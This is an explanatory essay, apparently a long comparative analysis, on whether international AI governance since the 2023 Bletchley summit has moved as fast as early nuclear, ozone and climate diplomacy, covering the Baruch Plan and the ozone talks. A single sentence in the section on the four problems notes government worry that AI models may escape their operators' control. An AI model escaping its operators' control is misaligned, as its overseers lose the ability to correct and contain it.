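# Three years of international AI governance compared with the first years of nuclear, ozone and climate diplomacy

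## What is being compared, and how to measure it

International AI governance is the set of declarations, expert bodies, forums and agreements through which states try to manage the effects of artificial intelligence across borders. States began to address the most advanced AI systems only recently. On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, jointly warned that such systems could do catastrophic harm. Three years later, observers disagree about how well governments have used the time.

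*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a Chatham House paper, states that international AI governance "has so far failed". UN Secretary-General António Guterres was far more positive in September 2025, when he called the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted a year earlier, "the first universal agreement on AI governance" (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*). Neither source gives a normal speed for comparison. Three years without a treaty is a poor record if states usually conclude treaties on new dangers within two years, but an ordinary one if they usually need ten.

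Existing comparisons of speed are loose because their figures depend on the chosen start date and on which achievement counts as the end point. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* uses the 21 years of climate conferences that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement, but the same series of conferences had already produced the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty with emission targets, in 1997. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich pointed out that it took over a decade after the Second World War to build the first international nuclear authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But a UN commission was already debating plans for such an authority in 1946.

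Most scholars who write about AI use the older cases as designs to copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys many such proposals, several of which combine features of the IAEA with features of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise treats IAEA inspections and IPCC assessments as references for AI. Röhrlich warned against simple analogies between nuclear technology and AI, and that warning applies strongly to proposals to copy an institution. Comparing speed requires only that governments in each case faced a danger none of them could handle alone and tried to agree on what to do. The question is whether governments achieved about as much in their first three years of work on AI as in the first years of nuclear, ozone and climate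 diplomacy, or noticeably less.

### The four problems

Nuclear weapons get their energy from splitting uranium or plutonium atoms, and a single one destroyed most of Hiroshima in August 1945. Countries can use much the same methods to produce electricity and bombs, which makes a ban on weapons alone hard to check.

Ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs ultraviolet sunlight high in the atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in spray cans and refrigerators, drift upward and release chlorine that destroys the ozone. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground and raises the risk of skin cancer and eye damage.

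Carbon dioxide and other gases cause climate change by trapping heat near the Earth's surface. Most of the carbon dioxide comes from burning coal, oil and gas, so limiting emissions affects how every country produces energy.

The AI problem concerns general-purpose models, which companies train on very large amounts of data and which can perform a wide range of tasks. Governments worry that people will use these models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that the models may escape their operators' control.

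### How states reach an agreement

A regime is the set of rules, bodies and habits through which states handle a problem together. Regimes usually start small. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010) gives three reasons: governments need time to agree that a problem exists, they want to try out a policy before committing to it, and they come to trust an institution only after they have seen it work. It would be unreasonable to expect a finished regime after three years in any of the four cases, so the useful comparison is between their early steps.

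The earliest diplomatic result is often a joint declaration, a shared statement by governments that creates no legal duty. But a document titled "declaration" can be a treaty if the states intended to bind themselves. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong as an example.

Governments that want a treaty then issue a negotiating mandate, a formal instruction to a named body to draft an agreement. In environmental diplomacy this body is normally an intergovernmental negotiating committee, according to Laura Ivers's *From issue identification to entry into force*. Once delegates agree on the wording, they adopt the text, and governments sign it. Signing usually does not bind a state to the treaty's terms, but it does oblige the state to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. To become bound, the state must ratify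 the treaty, which generally means that its parliament or another national body approves it.

Even ratification takes full effect only at entry into force, when a treaty becomes law for the states that have ratified it. Negotiators normally write the condition for this into the text, often as a number of ratifications. Ivers gives the wait as 18 months for the Convention on Biological Diversity and 12 years for the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

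A treaty in force binds only the states that have consented to it, so even one with a hundred parties can fail to reduce the danger if key states stay out. Key states are those without which an agreement could not limit the danger: the United States and the Soviet Union in 1945, the main CFC producers in the ozone case, the largest emitters in the climate case, and the United States and China on AI. Ivers observes that countries in this position can take the lead or easily block progress.

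Governments often begin with a framework convention, a binding treaty that sets aims and procedures, and usually add specific limits later in a protocol, a further treaty under the convention. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, noted that lawyers have no fixed definition or model for framework conventions, but that the treaties typically contain objectives, broad commitments and a general system of governance. The ozone treaties are the standard example. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised in general terms to protect the ozone layer and cooperate on research, and in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they agreed to halve CFCs.

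Because of this two-part method, a "binding treaty" can require very little or a great deal. Bodansky and Diringer separate several things that people conflate when they call an agreement binding, including its legal form (whether it is a treaty), whether its wording is mandatory, how precise it is, and whether anyone reviews compliance. The 1992 UN climate convention is a treaty, but on emissions it sets only an "aim" of returning to 1990 levels. A binding limit, by contrast, is a legal duty to stop, cap or reduce the dangerous activity. It is most useful with verification, meaning checks that let others tell whether a state is complying.

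### When each case begins

Each case starts on the date of the first text in which governments jointly name a danger and say it needs international action. Other starting points are reasonable, but counting from the scientific discovery would mix the time diplomacy takes with the time it takes to convince politicians, and counting from the opening of treaty talks would leave out any years governments wasted before they began to talk. A joint text comes between the two, and historians can date one in each case.

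For nuclear weapons, the text is the declaration that President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed on 15 November 1945. They wrote of "means of destruction hitherto unknown", placed responsibility for a response on "the whole civilized world", and asked for a UN commission to propose controls on atomic energy, the elimination of atomic weapons and a system of inspection (Truman Library, 1945). The Soviet Union did not sign. A stricter rule that required Soviet agreement would move the start date by only a few weeks, to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow that December.

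Ozone fits the rule least well and only just satisfies it. The text is the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP's) *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, which a meeting in Washington adopted in March 1977 and UNEP reissued in 1981. The plan called continuing CFC emissions at 1973 levels or higher "a matter of concern". However, the people at the meeting were experts designated by governments and other organizations, as UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, wrote in his preface to UNEP's *Ozone Layer Proceedings of Meeting of Experts* (1979). They mostly recommended research, along with studies of what controls on emissions would cost. Still, representatives of 32 countries adopted the plan, and by doing so the governmental experts accepted that there was a potential problem, according to *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, a history by two UN agencies on the website of the US ocean and atmosphere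 agency, NOAA.

The climate case starts on 6 December 1988, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 43/53, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind*. The Assembly called climate change "a common concern of mankind" and decided that governments needed to deal with it promptly, within a global framework. It asked the new IPCC to consider, among other things, elements for a possible future convention. UN records list the resolution as adopted without a vote, so no state formally opposed it.

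For AI, the text is the Bletchley Declaration, which the countries agreed to on 1 November 2023, the first day of a two-day summit (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and described many of the risks as "inherently international in nature" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They planned only research, national policies and further summits. They did not ask any body to prepare an agreement, whereas the signatories in 1945 had.

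All of these dates have rivals, and the rivals are serious for ozone, climate and AI.

| Case | Start date | End of the three-year window | Rival start dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 15 November 1945 | 15 November 1948 | December 1945 |
| Ozone depletion | 9 March 1977 | 9 March 1980 | 1974, 1985 |
| Climate change | 6 December 1988 | 6 December 1991 | 1979, 1985 |
| AI | 1 November 2023 | 1 November 2026 | 2019 |

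The ozone meeting ran from 1 to 9 March 1977, and the table uses its last day. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had published the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone. Someone who distrusts a text by designated experts could instead start in 1985, when governments adopted the Vienna Convention, and this would bring the Montreal Protocol inside the window. On climate, scientists at the first World Climate Conference appealed to governments in 1979, and a scientific meeting at Villach in Austria in 1985 recommended a program for governments to support. The General Assembly recalled Villach in its 1988 resolution. It also reaffirmed a resolution of December 1987, in which members had agreed that UNEP should attach importance to climate change. The 1987 resolution instructed one agency, but a strict reader could start the climate case there, a year earlier.

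The alternative starting date for AI is 2019, when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a set of AI principles. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists the OECD recommendation and a similar one from UNESCO first among international efforts. Both concern ethics and trustworthy use, and their signatories did not warn of a catastrophe, so 2023 fits the rule better. But if governments took up AI as an international problem in 2019, they have had seven years rather than three.

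The comparison covers the three years after each start date because AI governance has had three years so far. Using the same length of time for each case may make governments look better than they should when a technology moves quickly. Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, told delegates in Geneva in July 2026 that AI was advancing at "runaway speed". If he is right, governments could keep up an ordinary diplomatic pace and still fall further behind the danger each year. A finding that progress is normal would therefore not show that it is adequate.

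### Six questions about what states achieved

Each case faces the same six questions at the end of its window. The possible answers are yes, partly and no.

1. Declaration. Have governments, including the key states, jointly declared the danger and the need for international action? The answer is "partly" if a key state stayed out, or if only designated experts adopted the text.
2. Assessment. Does a standing expert body report to governments on the danger at intervals? A single report, or a body that a key state rejects, earns "partly".
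3. Mandate. Have governments, including the key states, instructed a named body to draft an agreement? The answer is "partly" if a key state stands outside the process or if the instruction covers only a small part of the danger.
4. Draft. Are governments negotiating over a detailed draft or plan, from which a reader could tell which states would have to do what? A detailed draft that the key states ignore earns "partly".
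5. Binding text. Have the key states adopted a text that creates legal duties? The answer is "partly" if only some of them did, or only other states.
6. Limit. Have states, including the key states, agreed on a measurable limit to the dangerous activity, such as a number with a deadline or a clear prohibition? Limits that single countries or small groups set for themselves earn "partly".

A binding text counts once it is adopted, even if it has not entered into force. Ratification depends on national parliaments as well as diplomats, and very few treaties could complete every stage in three years. Requiring entry into force would give nearly every case the same answer, so it would not show how AI compares with the others.

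The questions are in roughly the order in which diplomats like to proceed, but actual regimes do not follow it, so a case cannot be placed at a single stage. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, an environmental organization, began drafting what became the endangered species treaty CITES before a UN conference in 1972 called for governments to prepare one. The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution was binding but set no limit. Bodansky and Diringer report that it provided for monitoring and research instead of commitments, because governments still disagreed about how bad acid rain was. States sharply cut their use on the high seas of driftnets, huge fishing nets that catch almost everything in their path, under a General Assembly resolution that created no legal duty.

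On a ladder, the air pollution convention would rank above the driftnet resolution, although states did more about driftnets. Six separate answers keep that difference visible. Adding them up would be unwise, because a total would give a scientific panel the same weight as a cap on the dangerous activity. Separate answers can still miss reversals. Bodansky and Diringer note that regimes sometimes move backwards as interest fades, and a "yes" for a step that states took in the first year of a window will not show that they had begun to abandon it by the third.

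## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1948: detailed plans and no agreement

Diplomacy on nuclear weapons started quickly. Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King signed their declaration about three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, and ten weeks later the United Nations set up a commission to propose a system of control. By June 1946 the commission had two rival plans, and in May 1948 it reported that it could not write a treaty.

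### A commission within ten weeks

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces proposals for international control of the bomb back to 1944, when it was still secret. That year the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. Neither did. In September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime research, warned the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years.

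The declaration of 15 November 1945 went part of the way toward what Bohr wanted. In the text on the Truman Library website, the three leaders accepted that no nation could keep a monopoly of the bomb and offered to exchange basic science with any country that would do the same. They would not release industrial know-how until there were "effective, reciprocal, and enforceable safeguards". They also suggested that the future UN commission might start with exchanges of scientists and information, then gather knowledge about the world's raw materials.

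The Soviet Union had no part in this proposal, so in December the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, took it to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted the commission to report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government distrusted the General Assembly, which it thought even more favorable to the United States. Byrnes accepted the Soviet demand on 23 December, according to the US State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945).

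The ministers then copied the four tasks in the November declaration almost word for word into their communiqué, which survives in the National Diet Library's *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC* (1945), a cable to General MacArthur's headquarters. The tasks were the exchange of basic science, control, disarmament and inspection. The ministers also kept the principle that the work should proceed in separate stages, each building confidence for the next, but they dropped the sentence about which stages might come first.

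The General Assembly adopted this text on 24 January 1946 as its first resolution, numbered 1 (I), which created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The vote was 47 to none, with four members not voting, according to UN General Assembly records. The Commission had one member from each of the eleven countries on the Security Council, plus one from Canada.

Within 70 days of the declaration, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Commission should propose how to eliminate atomic weapons. The United States, the only country that had any, had sponsored the idea. Agreement came easily partly because the resolution left the order of the steps open. Americans could read it as calling for inspection before disarmament, while Soviet readers could take it to mean a ban before controls. The Commission later broke down over this question.

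### The American plan

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to work out what the United States should propose. The committee gave the technical work to a board of consultants that included David Lilienthal, a former head of the federal electricity agency, the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, did most of the drafting. The result was the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

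The consultants began by rejecting the most obvious solution, a treaty in which states would promise not to make bombs and would admit inspectors. If every country could lawfully run plants that produced bomb material, inspectors would have to detect whether any of it was being diverted, in plants the owners knew far better than the inspectors did. In their covering letter, reproduced in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the committee members wrote that an organization resting on a mere commitment to "outlaw" atomic warfare offered "little hope" of security.

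The consultants proposed that no country should run such plants. A UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and every plant that made bomb material, and it would also operate reactors. States could still do peaceful research and generate electricity under license. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single power would end up with everything if the system collapsed and governments seized what was on their territory.

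Part of this scheme depended on Oppenheimer's idea that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by adding a different isotope, or variant, of the same element. He thought this would spoil the fuel for bombs but leave it usable in power stations, so countries could run their own power reactors without much danger. Other scientists criticized the idea soon after the report became public, and later experience has not supported it.

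Truman picked Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress and conservatives, to represent the United States on the Commission, and gave him authority to shape the policy. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He kept its central idea but gave the Authority a smaller role, leaving more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added punishments that no great power could block.

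Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he described an International Atomic Development Authority that would be set up roughly as follows.

1. Governments would negotiate a charter for the Authority. During the talks the United States would release only the information that delegates needed to understand its proposals.
2. After ratification, the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy, and bring them under its control.
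3. It would take over the management of all dangerous plants, and inspect and license the rest. The United States would hand over control of its own activities stage by stage.
4. Once the whole system was working and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and give the Authority its full know-how.

Baruch gave no dates for these stages and wanted the charter to settle how the system would move from one to the next.

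International ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, inspectors who found anyone else running one would not need to determine its purpose. The plant's existence would be, in Baruch's words, "an unambiguous danger signal". The Authority would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives, because Baruch believed it could detect cheating only if it knew more about bombs than any government did.

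Punishment had to be fast for the system to work. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against itself or a friend. Baruch therefore demanded that the veto should not protect a state that broke the agreement, though he limited this demand to atomic energy.

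### The Soviet reply

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented the three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). Its parties would agree never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Gromyko wanted governments to treat any violation as a crime against humanity but left the penalties to each country's laws. He proposed two committees, one to organize the exchange of scientific information and one to see that states observed the agreement. Both would work under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

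According to a July 1946 press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, Gromyko asked why any country should go on producing and stockpiling bombs if all countries agreed that atomic energy should serve only peaceful purposes.

The two governments therefore agreed on the goal of a world without national atomic weapons but disagreed on who should take the first risk. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would destroy its bombs almost at once in exchange for promises that nobody could yet check. According to OSTI's *international control*, a page from a US Energy Department history, American officials believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe while the US army was rapidly demobilizing, and they would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. Baruch also told the Commission that governments had tried simple renunciation before and that it had failed.

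The American plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and atomic plants first, while the United States went on making bombs until some unspecified later date. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* questioned this order. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made a similar criticism and compared the plan to a card game. He argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its raw materials, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted in the early stages and then withdrawn.

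Soviet officials also feared that inspectors who knew where the atomic plants were could help bombers target them. The fear was reasonable, since several senior American generals favored a preventive attack on the Soviet Union during these years. Soviet officials had little confidence in the Authority's neutrality either. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international control body would probably be American in practice.

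Most of the public dispute was about the veto, which probably mattered less. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, other countries would be free to respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. They suggest that Baruch had emphasized it so much in public that he could no longer back down.

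### From the first vote to the impasse

The Soviet position moved a little in the autumn of 1946. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, traces the change through cables in Stalin's personal archive. On 12 October Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet case looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 29 October Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a device for preserving the American monopoly. Nine days later, after American criticism that he had offered nothing on international control, he proposed to Stalin that the Soviet Union call for permanent control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed within two days. From then on both the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspection in principle, although the Soviet version kept it inside the Security Council system.

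Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted its first report, which included his proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko again asked for an early ban on atomic weapons, and the majority answered in the report that a ban should be part of a complete control treaty. Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a collection of reporting from that year, includes an account of the day.

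The vote was not binding. The Commission could only make recommendations, and its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the December vote in the Security Council, but they are right that observers took the Soviet abstention as a sign that the veto would follow. On 10 March 1947 the Council told the Commission to continue its work and prepare a draft treaty.

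The Commission never produced an agreement. The Soviet delegation offered more detailed control proposals in June 1947, and the majority passed a second report by ten votes to one, according to a US government chronology in ICAAD's nuclear archive. In March 1948 Britain, Canada, China and France rejected the Soviet proposals in a joint statement, which newspapers carried under headlines such as *ATOMIC ENERGY* (Papers Past). They said the scheme would not prevent states from diverting atomic material or provide an effective way to detect secret plants, and they saw no point in discussing it further.

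On 17 May 1948 the Commission voted nine to two to suspend its work. It wrote in the *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) that it had "reached an impasse" and could not prepare a draft treaty, although it believed it had made clear the essentials of a workable plan. The Soviet delegation disagreed about the Commission's task, which it described in the United Nations record as prohibiting atomic weapons and establishing control, in that order.

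A US State Department telegram of June 1948 instructed the American delegate to use the Security Council debate to show the world that the majority plan was sound and that the Soviet Union had refused it. The telegram gave detailed instructions for a Soviet veto, but only one sentence for "the unlikely event of an affirmative Soviet vote", telling the delegate to adjourn and wait for further orders. On 22 June, nine members voted in favor and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against, as the State Department had expected.

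The Soviet position was equally fixed. In November 1948, when the three-year window closes, officials in Moscow drafted instructions on a proposal for atomic production quotas. As the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarizes them, quotas were useless unless states first prohibited the weapons.

### What governments did in the meantime

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union slowed its weapons program while negotiating. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946, the first 17 days after Baruch's speech. It tested three more in April and May 1948, as the Commission was giving up. Its stockpile rose from about seven bombs at the end of 1946 to about 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union had started a crash program in August 1945, and its first experimental reactor began working on 25 December 1946, five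 days before the Commission's vote.

The United States also stopped sharing nuclear information with its allies. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project, and the day after the November 1945 declaration Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King initialed a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. By the following May the governments were arguing over what those words meant (Acheson, 1946, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*). Congress ended the argument with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which put American atomic work under a new civilian commission and barred the exchange of information on industrial uses with any country until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Britain resumed its own program and tested a bomb in 1952.

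The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, nine months after the period covered here ended. Few in Washington had expected a test so soon. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually told people that the Soviets would need twenty years. A 1949 US intelligence report, cited by Carl Robichaud in Asterisk, gave mid-1953 as the most likely date and 1950 as the earliest possible. Bush and Conant's 1944 estimate was much closer.

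These forecasts affected the diplomacy because officials who believed the American monopoly would last for decades saw little reason to give it up in a bargain, and many of them did not fear an arms race they expected to win.

### Was an agreement ever possible?

The meetings and drafts do not show whether the governments meant what they proposed. Zaidi and Dafoe, relying mostly on historians' archival work, found that sincerity varied by person and by month. The people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed that it could work. Baruch was at best weakly committed, and he preferred no agreement to a weaker one because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Truman seems to have been attracted to the idea early in 1946 and to have lost interest by the middle of the year, as he came to see Soviet policy as aggressive. After that, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, his administration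 negotiated only for propaganda. The Soviet Union did much the same, and it also hoped to learn about the American program.

A detailed draft is therefore poor evidence that governments were close to agreeing. The Baruch Plan was far more specific than what diplomats normally produce in seven months, but by the time the Commission voted on it, the US government no longer expected it to succeed.

Secrecy made the American debate worse. Groves controlled most of the secret information and could win an argument by pointing out that his opponents had not seen it. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard doubted his view of how long the monopoly would last, but secrecy rules kept them from contesting it properly. Even military planners lacked information. In January 1946 they listed 17 Soviet cities and assumed they would need 196 bombs, when the country had only a handful. Truman was visibly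 shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were.

American public opinion both helped and hindered international control. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, yet 90 percent thought that other countries would soon build one. In October only 17 percent supported control through the Security Council, while 67 percent wanted the main powers to agree never to use the bomb in war. Pressure at home led Truman to commit to international control before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Support for cooperation fell in February 1946, when the press reported that Soviet spies had been after atomic secrets. The UN had created its Commission about three weeks earlier, and the Americans did not yet have a plan to put to it.

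People at the time disagreed about whether better terms would have brought the Soviet Union in, and Wallace's criticism implies that a fairer order of stages was at least worth trying. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better terms would have made the difference. They think the failure had several causes, each of which might have been enough. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. The two countries were also in conflict over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Stalin was fully committed to having a bomb. They think history would have had to go very differently for the two sides to reach an agreement, and they mention a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

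The strongest support for this view comes from the Soviet side. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on a bomb of his own, and thought Stalin knew that Truman would keep his. Holloway, who quotes the remark in the Wilson Center essay, found from the cables that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the talks, but concluded that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. It made sense for them to criticize the Baruch Plan and offer a coherent alternative while their own scientists caught up.

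This evidence is good but not conclusive. Gromyko was a participant recalling events many years later, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. An agreement seems to have been very unlikely after the spring of 1946. The few months before that are harder to judge, because neither government had yet presented a full plan to the other.

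### What came later

In 1949 a working committee of the Commission decided, by seven votes to two with two abstentions, that further discussion of the old proposals served no useful purpose, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The first lasting results came years later and were quite different from either plan.

The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, twelve years after the declaration. Under its basic agreements it inspects the materials and facilities that governments declare to it, but it owns no uranium mines or bomb plants. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but they went on testing underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, almost 23 years after the start date. The states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to pass on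 the technology, the others promised not to acquire the weapons, and the IAEA checked the second promise. The nuclear powers promised only to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline.

In June 1946, with two complete proposals to read, an observer could reasonably have expected a treaty within a few years, and by May 1948 no treaty at all. A treaty came in 1968, and its main sponsors were the United States and the Soviet Union, the two governments that had deadlocked the Commission. By then each had thousands of nuclear weapons, and they shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting any. France and China, which had tested their first bombs in 1960 and 1964, stayed out of the treaty until 1992.

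## The ozone layer: a fast treaty after a slow decade

Governments had been discussing the ozone problem for a decade by the time they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which halved CFCs on paper, in September 1987. They had adopted the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs, in March 1985. People who want governments to act faster on climate change or AI often point to the ozone layer, and many of them say that states solved the problem in about two years, but that figure covers only the last stage.

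| Counting from | Date | Time until the Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper | June 1974 | just over 13 years |
| The World Plan of Action | March 1977 | 10½ years |
| UNEP's decision to work on a convention | May 1981 | 6 years 4 months |
| The Vienna Convention | March 1985 | 2½ years |
| The opening of formal talks on the protocol | December 1986 | 9 months |

### A theory without measurements

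Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in *Nature*. CFCs are very stable, so they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that holds most of the ozone. Ultraviolet light there splits chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way before another reaction removes it. CFCs last for decades or longer, so the damage continues long after factories stop making them.

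According to NOAA's history, the experts who adopted the World Plan of Action in March 1977 divided its 21 research tasks among international agencies. For example, the World Meteorological Organization would monitor ozone, and the World Health Organization would gather statistics on skin cancer. Each country would pay for its own studies. The European Commission's *Fluorocarbons in the environment* (1977) reported a few months later that the meeting "did not discuss actions to control emissions".

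In May 1977 UNEP's Governing Council, the group of states that oversaw the agency, set up the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, as the plan had recommended. UN agencies, chemical manufacturers, and countries with large research programs sent experts. The committee met three times by the end of 1979 and regularly assessed the state of the science.

The committee's assessments showed no visible damage for governments to act on. UNEP's *Report of the Fourth Session* (1980) found no significant change of more than 2 percent in global ozone between 1958 and 1979. The committee's models predicted an eventual loss of about 10 percent if releases of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, continued at the 1977 rate, down from the 15 percent predicted a year earlier. The committee estimated the loss so far at about 1 percent, too little for the monitoring network to detect, since it could not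 pick out a human effect smaller than 3 to 6 percent. The chemistry that Molina and Rowland described in 1974 had held up, but a government that wanted proof before it acted could still reasonably wait.

### National bans and a European cap

Some governments acted before there was a treaty. The United States began to phase out CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, as Barbara Blum, deputy head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recalled in her *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1980). She told the Oslo meeting that Sweden and Norway had also banned CFC propellants and that Canada's ban would start in May. Spray cans were an easy first target because they release all their CFCs into the air and manufacturers could replace the propellant fairly cheaply.

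The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, then had nine members, several of them large CFC producers. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (1980) traced its policy, which concentrated on factories, to May 1978, when EEC ministers called on members not to add capacity for making CFC-11 and CFC-12. In December 1979 the ministers agreed to cut the use of these chemicals in aerosols by 30 percent from the 1976 level. Both measures became law with the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980), which gave industry until the end of 1981 to make the aerosol cut.

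European companies met the target easily. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1982)307* (1982), the European Commission reported that CFC sales for aerosols were 34.4 percent lower in 1981 than in 1976. Sales in 1981 were still about 116,000 tonnes. The cap on capacity was even easier to meet, because European factories could already produce more than they did. In 1991, the Council of the European Communities itself described these controls as having had "limited effect".

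Blum announced at Oslo that the United States would also propose to hold its CFC production at the 1979 level, about 551 million pounds a year. The next administration did not carry out the plan. Two weeks after her speech, UNEP's Governing Council recommended that governments significantly reduce their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and stop increasing capacity. UNEP (1981) later circulated the text, which was not legally binding.

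In May 1981, more than four years after the World Plan of Action, the Council decided to start work on a treaty. It set up a working group of legal and technical experts to prepare what UNEP called a "global framework convention". The group would cover research and monitoring as well as technologies that could gradually reduce emissions.

### Why the talks stalled

The working group first met in Stockholm in January 1982 to consider a draft convention from Finland, Norway and Sweden. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) lists seven meetings over the next three years, with experts from 50 countries attending at least one. Most of the draft convention concerned cooperation on research, and delegates gradually agreed on it. But they argued at length over legal details, including the terms on which the EEC could join alongside its member states.

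Delegates had much more trouble with CFC limits. The three Nordic countries proposed controls that became the basis for a separate draft protocol, but some did not think one was needed yet. UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1984), on a meeting in Vienna that January, records that one expert declined to discuss the draft because she thought research should come first. Another objected to the words "phase out", and a third suggested "gradually reduce" instead. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1984)549* (1984) described "grave disagreement" between the EEC and the United States at the same meeting.

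The disagreement was about which activity to limit. The United States, Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden, known as the Toronto group, wanted each country to choose among several ways to reduce emissions, mainly by ending most CFC use in spray cans. The EEC wanted a single rule, a ceiling on production capacity. Each side was asking others to do what it had already done. An aerosol ban would have hit a large European market but cost the Americans almost nothing after 1978. The Europeans could have accepted a capacity cap at little cost, while the Americans would have been kept from building new factories as demand grew for refrigerators, foam and solvents.

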